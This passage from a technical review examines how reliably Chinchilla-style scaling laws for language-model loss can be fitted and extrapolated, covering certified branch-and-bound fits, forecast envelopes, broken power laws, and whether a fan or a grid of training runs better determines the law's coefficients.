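Mlodozeniec and Frei replace the standard search with branch and bound, a method that divides the parameter space into boxes and discards every box that provably cannot contain the best fit. Each box sets a range for each of the five parameters. The method needs a quick way to calculate a lower limit on the fitting error across the infinitely many settings in a box.

A change of coordinates makes this possible. Let N_min and D_min be the smallest model size and the smallest number of tokens among the runs. The Chinchilla law then becomes

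L = E + a·r^s + b·q^t, with s = ln(N/N_min) and t = ln(D/D_min).

Here a = A/N_min^α is the size term of the smallest model, and r = e^(−α) is the factor by which this term shrinks each time N grows by a factor of e. Similarly, b = B/D_min^β and q = e^(−β). The new parameters give the same predictions as the old ones. Since s and t are zero or positive for every training run, raising any of the five new parameters never lowers a predicted loss.

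Within a box, each run's prediction is therefore lowest when all five parameters take their lowest values and highest when they all take their highest. Evaluating the formula at these two corners is enough to bound the run's predictions over the whole box.

The original parameters would also allow such bounds, since a higher A always raises the size term and a higher α lowers it. But the bounds would be much looser, because A is the size term of a hypothetical model with one parameter. If A is fixed and α ranges from 0.33 to 0.35, the size term at 1 billion parameters varies by 51%. If a is fixed and the smallest model has 100 million parameters, the size term varies by only 5%.

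Suppose, for example, that two models trained on the same number of tokens have losses of 2.774 at 100 million parameters and 2.354 at 1 billion. The data term is then the same for both models and can be added to the floor, which leaves three parameters to fit. Consider the box with a combined floor of 2.0 to 2.1, a from 0.8 to 0.9, and r from 0.72 to 0.76, which corresponds to exponents of 0.27 to 0.33. The lowest values of all three parameters predict losses of 2.800 and 2.375, both about 0.9% too high. No fit in the box predicts lower losses, so every fit has an error of at least 8.7 × 10⁻⁶. A search that has already found a fit with an error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ can discard the entire box.

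The full search works as follows:

1. Start a list that contains one box, the whole search region.
2. Take the box with the smallest lower limit from the list and cut it in half across its widest side.
3. Calculate the fitting error at two opposite corners of each half, and remember the best fit found so far.
4. Discard any half whose lower limit is no better than that fit, and add the others to the list.
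5. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest lower limit on the list.

The lower limit may be too low, because the setting that best fits one run may not be the one that best fits another. It becomes more accurate as the boxes shrink, which guarantees that the search ends.

The result includes a certified lower bound on the error. If the best fit has an error of 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the smallest remaining lower bound is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, no parameters in the search region can have an error below 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. Researchers can also use this bound to check fits from any other software.

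A second search finds the prediction envelope, the range of losses that near-optimal fits predict for a target run. To find the upper edge, it orders the boxes by the highest loss that any fit inside them could predict for that run. It discards boxes in which every fit exceeds the tolerance and splits the rest. When the box at the top of the list contains only fits within the tolerance plus a small slack, its highest prediction becomes the upper edge. The same search, ordered by lowest possible loss, finds the lower edge. This takes much less computation than mapping all near-optimal parameters, because the search spends little time on boxes with moderate predictions.

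### From loss to compute

Mlodozeniec and Frei measure the disagreement between two fits as the ratio of the compute they predict is needed to reach the same loss. These ratios are large even when the predicted losses are close, because the loss curve is very flat at large scales.

If each model has the compute-optimal size, the size and data terms shrink at the same rate and the Chinchilla law simplifies to

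L = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β),

where K is a constant. Solving for the compute gives

C = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ).

A small change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute about 1/(γ(L − E)) times as large. The closer the loss is to the floor, the more compute a given improvement requires.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the Chinchilla law to the reconstructed runs and obtained γ = 0.178. The table combines this exponent with the floor and coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues' replication.

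| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss above the floor (nats) | Gain from doubling compute (nats) | Compute multiplier for a loss 0.02 nats lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.10 | 0.128 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 0.48 | 0.056 | 1.3 |
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 0.025 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.094 | 0.011 | 3.8 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.041 | 0.005 | 40 |

A difference of 0.02 nats, about 1% of the total loss, corresponds to 10% more compute at the scale of a small experiment and 40 times more compute at 10²⁷ FLOPs. The floor in this fit has a standard error of 0.03 nats, almost as much as the loss that remains above it at 10²⁷ FLOPs. If the target loss is below the floor of one of the two fits, no amount of compute will reach it under that fit, and the ratio between the two fits' compute predictions is infinite.

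Forecasts also depend on the exponent γ. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained γ = 0.16 when they fitted a neural network, instead of the Chinchilla law, to the same runs. Halving the loss above the floor takes 49 times the compute if γ is 0.178, and 76 times if it is 0.16.

The decision determines whether the gap in loss or the gap in compute matters more. A 1% error in loss may be acceptable for predicting the loss of a run that is already planned. The compute ratio is more relevant for predicting when models will reach a certain loss, or for estimating how much compute a new training method would save.

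### Four published sets of runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei applied their method to four sets of training runs. Three sets consist of isoFLOP slices, and the fourth consists of runs at five token-to-parameter ratios, from about 10 to 160.

| Runs | Number | Largest compute (FLOPs) | Forecast at 300 times that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (reconstructed) | 123 | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 (reconstructed) | 133 | 1.0 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
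| Delphi, an open suite of language models | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Apple models trained on the DCLM dataset | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Because of optimizer error, the standard search from 3,125 starting points gave fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the certified minimum. A denser grid of starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs, a search from only 32 points found a better fit than the search from 3,125.

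Some of this error may have arisen because the optimizer stopped too early. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber loss over the runs and left the optimizer's stopping rules at their default values. Averaging the loss also caused early stopping in the original Chinchilla fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei varied the number of starting points but not the stopping rules, so it is unclear how much of the error would disappear if the objective were multiplied by a large constant.

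They also describe an alternative that needs less computation, which Czech and co-workers proposed in 2026. Once the two exponents are fixed, the floor and the scale coefficients enter the formula linearly, so ordinary least squares can solve for them and only the exponents require a search. This works for squared errors in the loss itself but not for the usual Huber loss of logarithmic residuals, which extrapolates better in Mlodozeniec and Frei's experience.

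For the forecasts, they looked among all the parameter settings that fit at least as well as the standard fit for the ones that predict the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the set of runs, these extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On the curve behind the compute table above, reducing compute from 9 × 10²³ FLOPs by a factor of 14 raises the loss by about 0.09 nats (4% of the total), and reducing it by a factor of 146 raises the loss by 0.21 nats (11%).

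These factors combine optimizer error and ambiguity. If the standard fit is 180% above the minimum, the threshold admits many fits that are clearly worse than the best one, and a better optimizer would exclude them. If it is only 2% above, most of the spread must be ambiguity. Separating the two would require certified envelopes around the true minimum, which took too much computation for five parameters. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 2⁵ = 32. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore searched locally for the extreme fits from 20 starting points. This search can miss more extreme fits, but every fit it finds meets the threshold, so for the chosen thresholds the true ranges are at least as wide as those reported.

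The Delphi runs also provide evidence in favour of extrapolation. Marin reports in the model card for one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, that it registered a forecast before training its largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and used 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. On the curve behind the compute table, a 0.2% error in loss at this scale corresponds to about 11% more or less compute.

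This result is much better than a range of 14 to 146 would suggest, but the two are compatible. The range contains every forecast that the data allow, and the single forecast that researchers publish may be close to the truth. However, this is only one success, on one suite at 24 tokens per parameter, and another team cannot use it to decide in advance which of its own near-optimal fits to trust.

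### Synthetic data with a break

The clearest evidence of ambiguity comes from synthetic data and a three-parameter law, L = E + A·C^(−α), for which Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify all their results. They generated ten losses at compute values between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with 2% noise. The true curve consisted of two power laws joined at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with an exponent of 0.47 before the join and 0.33 after it.

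They then fitted the law twice, starting once from each segment's parameters. The two fits differed in error by less than 0.12%, and the better one was certified to be within 0.02% of the minimum. But at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 300 times the largest training compute, one fit predicts a loss that the other predicts for only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a 74.6-fold difference in compute. At this scale, the certified envelope for all fits within 1% of the minimum ran from 0.120 to 0.239.

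Optimizer error cannot explain this gap. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the true curve so that several near-optimal laws would fit it, so the factor of 74.6 is an example of what can happen, not an estimate of what usually happens. The curve is also much steeper than a language model's. Without noise, it falls from 9.4 to 0.3 over the training range and has no floor.

The three-parameter law cannot reproduce the join, which visibly worsens the fit. The Huber loss is nearly proportional to the size of the residuals, so the reported minimum of 5.92 × 10⁻⁵ implies that even the best fit misses the data by about 6% on average. Noise of 2% would cause much smaller errors, so a plot of the residuals should have raised suspicion.

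The envelope also excludes the true value. The published formula for the synthetic curve gives a loss of 0.045 at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, but the lowest near-optimal forecast is 0.120. The drop in the exponent at the join slows the decline, and a law with a floor fits that slowdown as an approach to the floor. All the near-optimal fits therefore predict a loss more than two and a half times the true value.

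### What the tolerance and the box leave out

An envelope like the one in the synthetic example differs from a confidence interval because its 1% tolerance is a choice, and the statistical meaning of that tolerance depends on the number of runs. If the noise follows a double-exponential distribution, which roughly matches the Huber loss with a small threshold, raising the fitting error by 1% lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.01 per run. With 10 runs, the total drop is 0.1, far below the 1.92 that marks the edge of a 95% profile interval, and that interval would include fits up to 21% worse than the best. With 240 runs, the same 1% lowers the log-likelihood by 2.4, which exceeds 1.92.

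The certificate covers only the search region. In the synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei limited the exponent to 0.71 and the floor to 1.1 times the smallest observed loss. These limits are reasonable, but a fit outside them could have a lower error or give a more extreme forecast. The method also treats each observed loss as exact, so the envelope does not include variation between training runs.

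### Regressions without a scaling formula

If the formula is wrong, a perfect optimizer will not fix the forecast. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest using general-purpose regression methods instead of a formula. They fitted two, a small three-layer neural network and kernel regression, to the 240 reconstructed Chinchilla runs left after removing the five outliers. Kernel regression predicts a run's loss from nearby runs, giving closer ones more weight. Their kernel is the sum of a function of size, a function of data and a function of both, so unlike the Chinchilla law it allows size and data to interact.

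Each method was trained on a random 80% of the runs and tested on the remaining 20%, with results averaged over 20 such splits. Both regressions nearly halved the Chinchilla law's mean squared error on the test runs, which means the typical error fell by a little under 30%. On the paper's own runs with two-layer transformers, the Chinchilla law did 30 to 40 times worse than the regressions.

The Chinchilla law seems to fall short in assuming a single data exponent for all model sizes. Fitting a separate curve in D for each model size gave exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6 and reduced the mean squared error from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, though part of this reduction comes from having many more free parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted parameters depend on which range of runs is included, and their confidence intervals do not account for this.

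These results are good evidence that the Chinchilla law is only an approximation within the range of the data, but they do not show that the regressions would forecast a larger run better. In a random split, most test runs have neighbours of similar size and data in the training set, so the test measures interpolation. Far from all the runs, the kernel's weights go to zero and its prediction returns to the average training loss, so a huge model would be predicted to do no better than a medium-sized one. The network's prediction eventually becomes linear in its inputs, so if the predicted loss is still falling, it will eventually drop below any lower bound.

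Barkeshli and colleagues used the regressions only within the range of N and D covered by their training runs. Even there, they had to remove values near the edges by hand because the compute-optimal curves behaved erratically. They then fitted a power law with a floor to the resulting curve of loss against compute. Extending that fit to larger compute budgets again relies on three parameters that can trade off against one another.

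A curve can fit the observed range very closely and still extrapolate badly. For example, a quadratic in ln N can match the size term, computed with the values of Hoffmann and colleagues, to within about 0.001 nats between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. That error is smaller than the noise in most experiments. But the quadratic reaches its minimum at about 6 billion parameters, and the predicted loss rises after that. The prediction is 0.10 nats too high at 10 billion parameters and 0.42 nats too high at 100 billion. No test on held-out runs between 100 million and 1 billion parameters would reveal the problem.

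Data within the range can still rule out formulas that are badly wrong. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves that level off at a floor, and in all but one case the power law had a mean squared error at least five times lower. They also refitted six Pythia language models with and without a loss floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by almost a factor of two and raised the squared error nearly tenfold.

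### Broken power laws

A more flexible formula can also be designed for extrapolation. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allow the exponent to change at one or more points. With a single break, their law for a quantity x, such as the amount of training data, is

L = E + B·x^(−c)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f).

The break is at x = d. Well below it, the excess over E falls with exponent c, and well above it with exponent c + g. The parameter f determines how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds three parameters. If g is negative, the curve can flatten or rise after a break, which an ordinary power law with a positive exponent cannot do.

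They tested how well the law extrapolates, using a benchmark that fits each formula to smaller amounts of data and scores it on larger ones. The law gave better forecasts than all four simpler formulas on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The next best formula won on at most 14% of the tasks in either group.

The broken law has a smaller advantage on language-model loss, the kind of loss that the Chinchilla law describes. It was best on three of the benchmark's five language-model loss curves. Its errors across the five ranged from 0.04% to 0.10%, compared with 0.03% to 0.17% for a plain power law with a floor. The extra parameters can also increase the error. On one image task, the broken law had a logarithmic error of 0.20, compared with 0.14 for the simplest power law.

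A break that lies well beyond the data cannot be detected from them. Suppose f is 0.1 and g is 1, which gives a sharp break after which the exponent rises by one. At ten times the scale of the break, it has reduced the excess loss by an additional factor of ten, but at half that scale the reduction is only 0.01%. The Jacobian columns for d, f and g are almost zero for every run well below the break, so these runs do not determine the three parameters.

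Caballero and colleagues encountered this problem with a transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, which removed most of the noise. Even so, they could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

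## Predicting loss at ratios that were not trained

A forecast can extrapolate beyond the data without involving a larger model, for example by predicting the loss of a network of a familiar size trained on fifty times as many tokens per parameter. Such predictions are sensitive to how A and B trade off against each other, which runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters leave undetermined.

### The error at another ratio

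Suppose that both exponents equal α and that every run has k tokens per parameter, so that the losses depend on A and B only through the sum A + B·k^(−α). Changing A by δ and B by −δ·k^α leaves this sum unchanged. At another ratio k′, the model trains on D = k′N tokens, and the predicted loss changes by

δ·N^(−α) − δ·k^α·(k′N)^(−α) = δ·N^(−α)·(1 − (k/k′)^α).

If α = β = 0.34, k = 20 and A = B = 400, lowering A to 300 requires raising B to about 677. The table compares the two laws for a model with 1 billion parameters. It shows only the loss above the floor, because the floor is the same for both laws.

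| Tokens per parameter | A = 400, B = 400 (nats) | A = 300, B = 677 (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.851 | +0.154 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.602 | +0.052 |
| 20 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.421 | 0.384 | −0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.382 | 0.318 | −0.064 |

The difference changes sign at the trained ratio. At this model size, it cannot exceed 0.087 nats at higher ratios, because the data term vanishes with unlimited data and only the size terms remain, but it has no such limit at lower ratios. The difference also shrinks as models grow. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, it falls from 0.064 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.029 for one with 10 billion.

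A gap of 0.064 nats is about 3% of the total loss if the floor is 1.69, but large compared with the benefit of the extra data. The law with A = 400 predicts that going from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by 0.093 nats, while the law with A = 300 predicts a drop of 0.157 nats, which is 69% more.

The choice of 300 is arbitrary, because any A between 0 and 544 can be paired with a nonnegative B to give the same losses at 20 tokens per parameter. Even perfect measurements at this ratio would therefore show only that the loss at 1,000 tokens per parameter is between 0.125 and 0.474 nats above the floor.

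### Why isoFLOP curves expose the error

An isoFLOP curve crosses the trained ray, so it includes ratios above and below the trained one. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The next table shows what the same two laws predict along the curve for that budget.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | A = 400, B = 400 (nats above floor) | A = 300, B = 677 (nats above floor) |
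|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 80 | 0.540 | 0.499 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 2 billion | 5 | 0.434 | 0.476 |
| 4 billion | 1.25 | 0.419 | 0.504 |

With A = 400, the curve is still falling at 4 billion parameters and reaches its minimum at 4.5 billion. With A = 300, the minimum is at 1.35 billion. When the exponents are equal, the optimal ratio is

D*/N* = (B/A)^(1/α),

which gives 1 token per parameter for one law and 11 for the other. Varying A between 0 and 544 produces every possible optimal ratio, so runs on this ray contain no information about the best way to spend a budget. One more run at half or twice the model size would help a great deal, because the two laws differ there by 0.041 nats, about eight times the noise of 0.005 nats assumed in earlier examples.

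Plotting losses by compute is useful because the error appears as a tilt, with the fitted curves passing through the runs on the trained ray and missing those on either side. The plot does not change the size of any error, since C = 6ND only relabels the runs. Kricheli and colleagues prove this formally.

Some published recommendations lie well outside the range of ratios used to fit them. Kricheli and colleagues cite the developers of the MiniCPM language models, who recommended 192 tokens per parameter after fitting a law to ratios from 10 to 60. They also cite a study of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The study recommended ratios between 0.12 and 0.68, but its training runs had ratios of about 8 to 488. These recommendations may still be right, but they depend on the part of the fit that the training runs constrain least.

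### Models trained far past the compute-optimal ratio

The compute-optimal ratio minimizes the loss for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is roughly proportional to model size. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives this as the reason developers train small models on so much data. Its figures imply about 290 tokens per parameter for Llama-2-7B and 860 for Gemma-7B. OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at 17.5 times the Chinchilla recommendation. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

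Before training such a model, a developer wants to know how large a model it can replace. Under the example law with A = 400, a 1-billion-parameter model trained at 1,000 tokens per parameter reaches the same loss as a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained at 20. Under the law with A = 300, it reaches the same loss as a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained at 20. The smaller model therefore reduces compute per query by either a little under half or more than two thirds, and runs at 20 tokens per parameter cannot distinguish between these two cases.

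Forecasts at high ratios can still be accurate. Gadre and colleagues, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), trained models at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter and found that a scaling law predicted the results reliably. They fitted the law to five runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320, as Kricheli and colleagues point out. A single run far from the ray can limit the exchange between A and B, but any noise in that run directly affects their estimated values.

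The OLMo ladder, a set of small models for forecasting larger ones, is another favourable case. A law fitted to runs with 20 to 200 tokens per parameter predicted results for a 7-billion-parameter model at 571 tokens per parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model at 385. Kricheli and colleagues quote errors of 5.2% and 6.6% in the predicted loss on benchmark answers. They add that these close forecasts don't show that the fit correctly separated the effect of model size from the effect of data.

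Predictions at more extreme ratios show signs of a systematic error. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained models at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Quality kept improving, but they found that the standard fitting procedure overestimates how much extra data helps in very data-heavy runs. A wrong split between A and B can cause this error. It can also occur if the formula's single data exponent does not apply across the whole range, in which case determining A and B precisely would not help.

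### The holdout theorem

The example assumed equal exponents. If they differ, the exchange between A and B has a small effect on the ray as well. Raising A by 1 and lowering B by k^β changes each loss on the ray by

N^(−α) − N^(−β) ≈ −(α − β)·N^(−α)·ln N,

where the approximation is for a small exponent gap. The effect shrinks to zero with the gap. At another ratio k′, the same exchange changes the loss by N^(−α) − (k/k′)^β·N^(−β), which does not.

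These two effects set a minimum for the uncertainty of an off-ray prediction. Let u be any direction in which the parameters can change, and g the derivatives of the new prediction. The variance of the prediction is at least

σ²·(g·u)²/‖Ju‖².

The numerator contains the effect of u on the new prediction, and the denominator contains its total effect on the training runs. For the exchange between A and B, the denominator is proportional to ε², so the variance grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as the exponent gap ε shrinks. It actually grows much faster because a single ray also determines the exponents poorly. In high-precision calculations with all five parameters free, Kricheli and colleagues found that it grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the gap multiplies the variance by about 64.

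If the runs cover the plane of N and D, the variance stays bounded as the gap shrinks. Kricheli and colleagues combine the two results to prove that, for a small enough gap, a non-collinear design predicts held-out runs with a lower expected root-mean-square error than a single ray does, as long as at least some of those runs lie off the trained ray. The theorem covers all four laws, provided the law for repeated data is applied to runs that do not repeat data.

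The theorem requires a correct formula and independent, normally distributed noise that is small enough for the linear approximation to work. It is also a limit result, so it does not give how small the gap must be for a particular set of runs. For several rays, it proves only that the ratio between the two designs' errors stays bounded as the gap shrinks, not which error is smaller.

A wrong formula can reverse the result. Each design then has a bias, the error that would remain if its runs contained no noise, and the expected squared error on the held-out runs is

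bias² + σ²·V,

where V is the average prediction variance for noise of unit variance. The non-collinear design wins only if its advantage in variance exceeds any disadvantage in bias. Such a disadvantage is possible because a formula that works well along one ray may fit a wide range of ratios badly.

### A fan of rays against a grid

Kricheli and colleagues tested the effect of the design with about 1,900 language models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. They used five collections of text: two from the web (C4 and RedPajama), Wikipedia, academic papers (peS2o), and synthetic educational text (Cosmopedia). For each collection, they compared their fan of twelve ratios between 1 and 5 with their grid of twelve dataset sizes. Both designs used the same ten model sizes, with 120 runs each.

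The fits from both designs were tested on the same held-out runs. One group extended the fan to larger models and to ratios of 6 to 7 tokens per parameter. The other extended the grid in a similar way, with datasets of 300 million to 401 million tokens. For the smallest model, 300 million tokens is about 60 per parameter, twelve times the highest ratio in the fan.

Each model trained for three epochs, or passes over its data. The researchers fitted the Chinchilla, Kaplan and Droppo–Elibol laws separately to the losses from each epoch, and the repeated-data law to all three epochs together. Ten fits for each of five text collections, each with 30 random seeds for the optimizer, gave 1,500 comparisons.

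The grid had the lower error in 1,460 of them, or 97.3%. Averaged over all fits, the share of variance explained (R²) on the held-out runs was 0.932 for the grid and 0.837 for the fan, and the root-mean-square errors were 0.156 and 0.237. On the training runs, the fan had the higher R², at 0.985 compared with 0.953 for the grid. A fan is easier to fit because its runs cover a narrower range, so a good fit to the training runs is a poor guide to which design will predict better.

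The grid did better in at least 93% of the comparisons for every text collection, every law and every epoch. It also did better in 98.7% of the comparisons in a repeat on Wikipedia with models trained at lower numerical precision, though that repeat lacked 14 of the 42 held-out runs that extended the fan.

The 30 seeds refit the same losses, so these percentages rest on less independent evidence than they appear to, and the interval of 96.4% to 98.0% leaves out training noise. The 50 combinations of text, law and epoch give a more informative count. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of them, but they are not fully independent either, because they share models and text.

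The grid outperformed the fan in 98.7% of comparisons on held-out runs that extended the grid, and in 72.1% on those that extended the fan. For Wikipedia and RedPajama, the second figure was close to 50%. The grid's large advantage is therefore mostly at ratios the fan never covered, as expected from the off-ray formula.

The grid and the fan differ in range as well as in shape. Judging by the model and dataset sizes, the grid includes ratios from about 0.2 to 55, a factor of roughly 260, while the fan covers a factor of 5. The experiment is good evidence that a wide range of ratios improves predictions at new ratios, but it does not show that a grid would predict better than a fan with the same range.

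### Two allocation exponents from Wikipedia

The two designs can lead to very different recommendations for allocating compute. For one optimizer seed and the final epoch on Wikipedia, the Chinchilla law implies N* ∝ C^0.36 when fitted to the fan and N* ∝ C^0.68 when fitted to the grid. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model under the fan fit is 5 times as large, and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters rises by a factor of 3.6. Under the grid fit, the optimal model is 23 times as large, and the ratio falls by a factor of 5.2.

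The comparison supports the claim that the allocation depends heavily on the design. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion Kricheli and colleagues draw, that an allocation derived from collinear runs reflects the design and not the data, and it doesn't show that 0.68 is right. In the grid fit, the loss floor ended at zero, the lowest value the optimizer allowed, which would mean that a large enough model could predict Wikipedia perfectly. Since errors in the floor also distort the exponents, neither value is a reliable guide for larger models.

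The models are also unusual in that embeddings make up 67% to 99% of their parameters and the number of layers ranges from 1 to 24 without rising steadily with model size. Two models with similar N can therefore have very different capacities, which a law based only on N and D cannot represent. The approximation C = 6ND is inaccurate for such models. This affects any interpretation of the allocation exponents, but not the comparison of prediction errors, which uses only N and D.

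### Bias and poorly determined coefficients

The theorem covers a single ray, but the fan has twelve, so the theorem cannot explain the fan's result. The prediction variances offer a possible explanation. Kricheli and colleagues used the Jacobian to calculate how much noise should affect the fan's predictions for the held-out runs off the fan, then compared this with the actual errors. The table gives the median standard deviation and the median error.

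| Law | Standard deviation expected from noise | Actual root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.048 | 0.242 |
| Kaplan | 0.049 | 0.366 |

The Kaplan law has the largest errors in the experiment. In the worst case, the first epoch on RedPajama, the average R² over 30 seeds was 0.52 for the fan and 0.90 for the grid. Yet this law has the best-conditioned Jacobian of the three laws, and noise affects its predictions about as much as the Chinchilla law's. Kricheli and colleagues therefore attribute the Kaplan law's error to bias.

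Squaring the figures in the table suggests that noise accounts for only about 4% of the Chinchilla law's squared error and 2% of the Kaplan law's. Most of the error must come from a formula that does not match the losses, or from fits that did not reach their minimum. The grid can still help when the formula is wrong, because its runs surround more of the region being predicted and pull the fit towards the losses there. This benefit is separate from determining A and B more precisely.

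The optimizer failed in 183 of the 900 Kaplan fits, leaving both scale coefficients at their random starting values and adjusting only the exponents. These failures were more common in fits to the grid (146) than in fits to the fan (37), so they cannot easily explain the grid's advantage, but they mean that many of the winning Kaplan fits had arbitrary coefficients.

A smaller trial at higher ratios gave a much weaker result. Its fan had ratios from 10 to 15, and its held-out ratios went up to 20. For the Chinchilla law on Wikipedia, the grid won 19 of 30 comparisons (63.3%, 95% interval 45.5% to 78.1%). The interval includes 50%, so the trial does not establish an advantage for either design. The held-out ratios were closer to the fan than the ratio of 60 was in the main experiment, which may have made them easier to predict from the fan.

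### Equal numbers of runs

To compare smaller designs, Kricheli and colleagues formed all 4,095 possible subsets of the fan's twelve rays and matched each with an equally large subset of the grid. They counted how often the grid subset predicted better, considering only fan subsets whose ratios fell short of a recommended minimum spread. Because this minimum depends on the chosen condition number, they averaged the results over 2,000 values of it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the grid won after the first epoch.

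| Text | Chinchilla | Droppo–Elibol | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 77.1 | 62.2 | 92.4 |
| RedPajama | 78.6 | 67.2 | 87.2 |
| Wikipedia | 88.0 | 65.9 | 79.8 |
| Cosmopedia | 51.8 | 45.5 | 72.4 |
| peS2o | 47.1 | 46.2 | 71.0 |
| Average | 68.5 | 57.4 | 80.6 |

The advantage is smaller than in the main experiment and depends on the text. For the Chinchilla and Droppo–Elibol laws, it disappears on the two specialized collections, Cosmopedia and peS2o. The advantage is largest for the Kaplan law, whose errors come mainly from bias.

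The calculated variances again do not explain most of these wins. For subsets with at least two rays, the grid had the lower expected variance in only 2% to 51% of pairs, depending on the law. These figures exclude grid subsets that could not determine all the parameters. The figure for the Chinchilla law was 5% with the parameter values of Hoffmann and colleagues. Kricheli and colleagues therefore describe the wins as an empirical finding that variance alone does not explain.

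Compared with single rays, the grid had the lower expected variance in 626 of 628 pairs when we used Hoffmann's values, where the exponent gap is 0.06. This result was calculated rather than tested on measured losses, but it suggests that the theorem's limit is relevant at a realistic exponent gap. With parameters fitted to the small models, the grid had the lower expected variance in 42% to 98% of pairs, depending on the law, partly because the fitted gaps were often much larger.

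### Published training runs

The best available check on larger models uses losses that other researchers have released. Kricheli and colleagues collected ten such releases from nine studies. Five together contain the final losses of 984 fully trained runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, Farseer's dense grid and the OLMo ladder. The other five also contain losses from intermediate checkpoints and cover models of up to 175 billion parameters.

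They divided each release into overlapping groups of neighbouring model sizes. In each group, they held out the 15% of runs with the lowest ratios and the 15% with the highest. They formed a collinear subset from runs whose ratios were within a factor of two of one another, and a non-collinear subset of the same size from the remaining runs. They fitted the Chinchilla and Kaplan laws to both subsets and compared the fits' errors on the held-out runs.

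The non-collinear subset won 47% of comparisons on the five releases of fully trained runs and 50% on all ten, so with equal numbers of runs, spreading out the ratios gave no average advantage. This is consistent with the theorem, because ratios within a factor of two do not form a single ray and real losses do not follow the formula exactly. But it is strong evidence against treating the 97.3% from the small models as a general win rate.

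Kricheli and colleagues also asked whether the benefit depends on how much better the spread of ratios is in the non-collinear subset. They measured spread relative to the threshold they had used to sort their own designs. On the five releases of fully trained runs, each tenfold increase in the non-collinear subset's advantage raised the relative error of the collinear subset by 40% (95% interval 24% to 52%). On all ten releases, the increase was only 4% (−10% to 21%).

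Much of this disagreement comes from one release, the training curves from a project called MAD, in which the effect was strongly reversed. Leaving MAD out raised the estimate for the other releases to 28%, with an interval of 16% to 41%. MAD includes checkpoints with as few as 0.00026 tokens per parameter, a very early stage of training where the usual formula may not apply. That would be a reason to exclude it, but the researchers decided to try this only after seeing the results.

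The researchers wrote the protocol before looking at any losses, then amended it six times, four of them after earlier results. One of these four amendments added the five sets of checkpoints and the two releases of fully trained runs that the first search had missed. The researchers document every amendment and the result that came before it, which makes the analysis easier to judge, but it is still not a preregistered test. The reported intervals are also too narrow because the groups of model sizes overlap.

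For groups centred at 1 billion parameters or more, the estimate from the fully trained runs was 28%, but the interval ran from −9% to 41%. When both subsets were on the same side of the threshold, the collinear subset did slightly better, and the non-collinear one did better in only 41% to 44% of comparisons. None of the collinear subsets at this scale was a single ray, so the case the theorem describes remains untested for models of this size.

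## Choosing training runs that identify the law

Training at more than one ratio of tokens to parameters separates A from B, but poorly if the ratios are close together. Kricheli and colleagues give a test of whether a planned set of ratios is wide enough. It needs only the ratios and a rough value of β, so a researcher can use it before training anything.

### The ratio-spread test

Suppose the exponents α and β are nearly equal and researchers train the same model sizes N at every ratio k = D/N. The Jacobian's column for A has entries N^(−α), and its column for B has entries D^(−β), which are close to k^(−β)·N^(−α). If all runs share one ratio, k^(−β) is constant and the columns are nearly proportional. With several ratios, the more k^(−β) varies, the less collinear the columns are.

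Write x for k^(−β), V for the variance of x across the trained ratios, and q for the average of x². Apart from a common factor, the part of JᵀJ that concerns A and B is then

[1, x̄; x̄, q],

where x̄ is the average of x. Its trace is 1 + q and its determinant is q − x̄², which equals V. For any 2 × 2 matrix with positive eigenvalues, the squared trace divided by the determinant is κ + 2 + 1/κ, so

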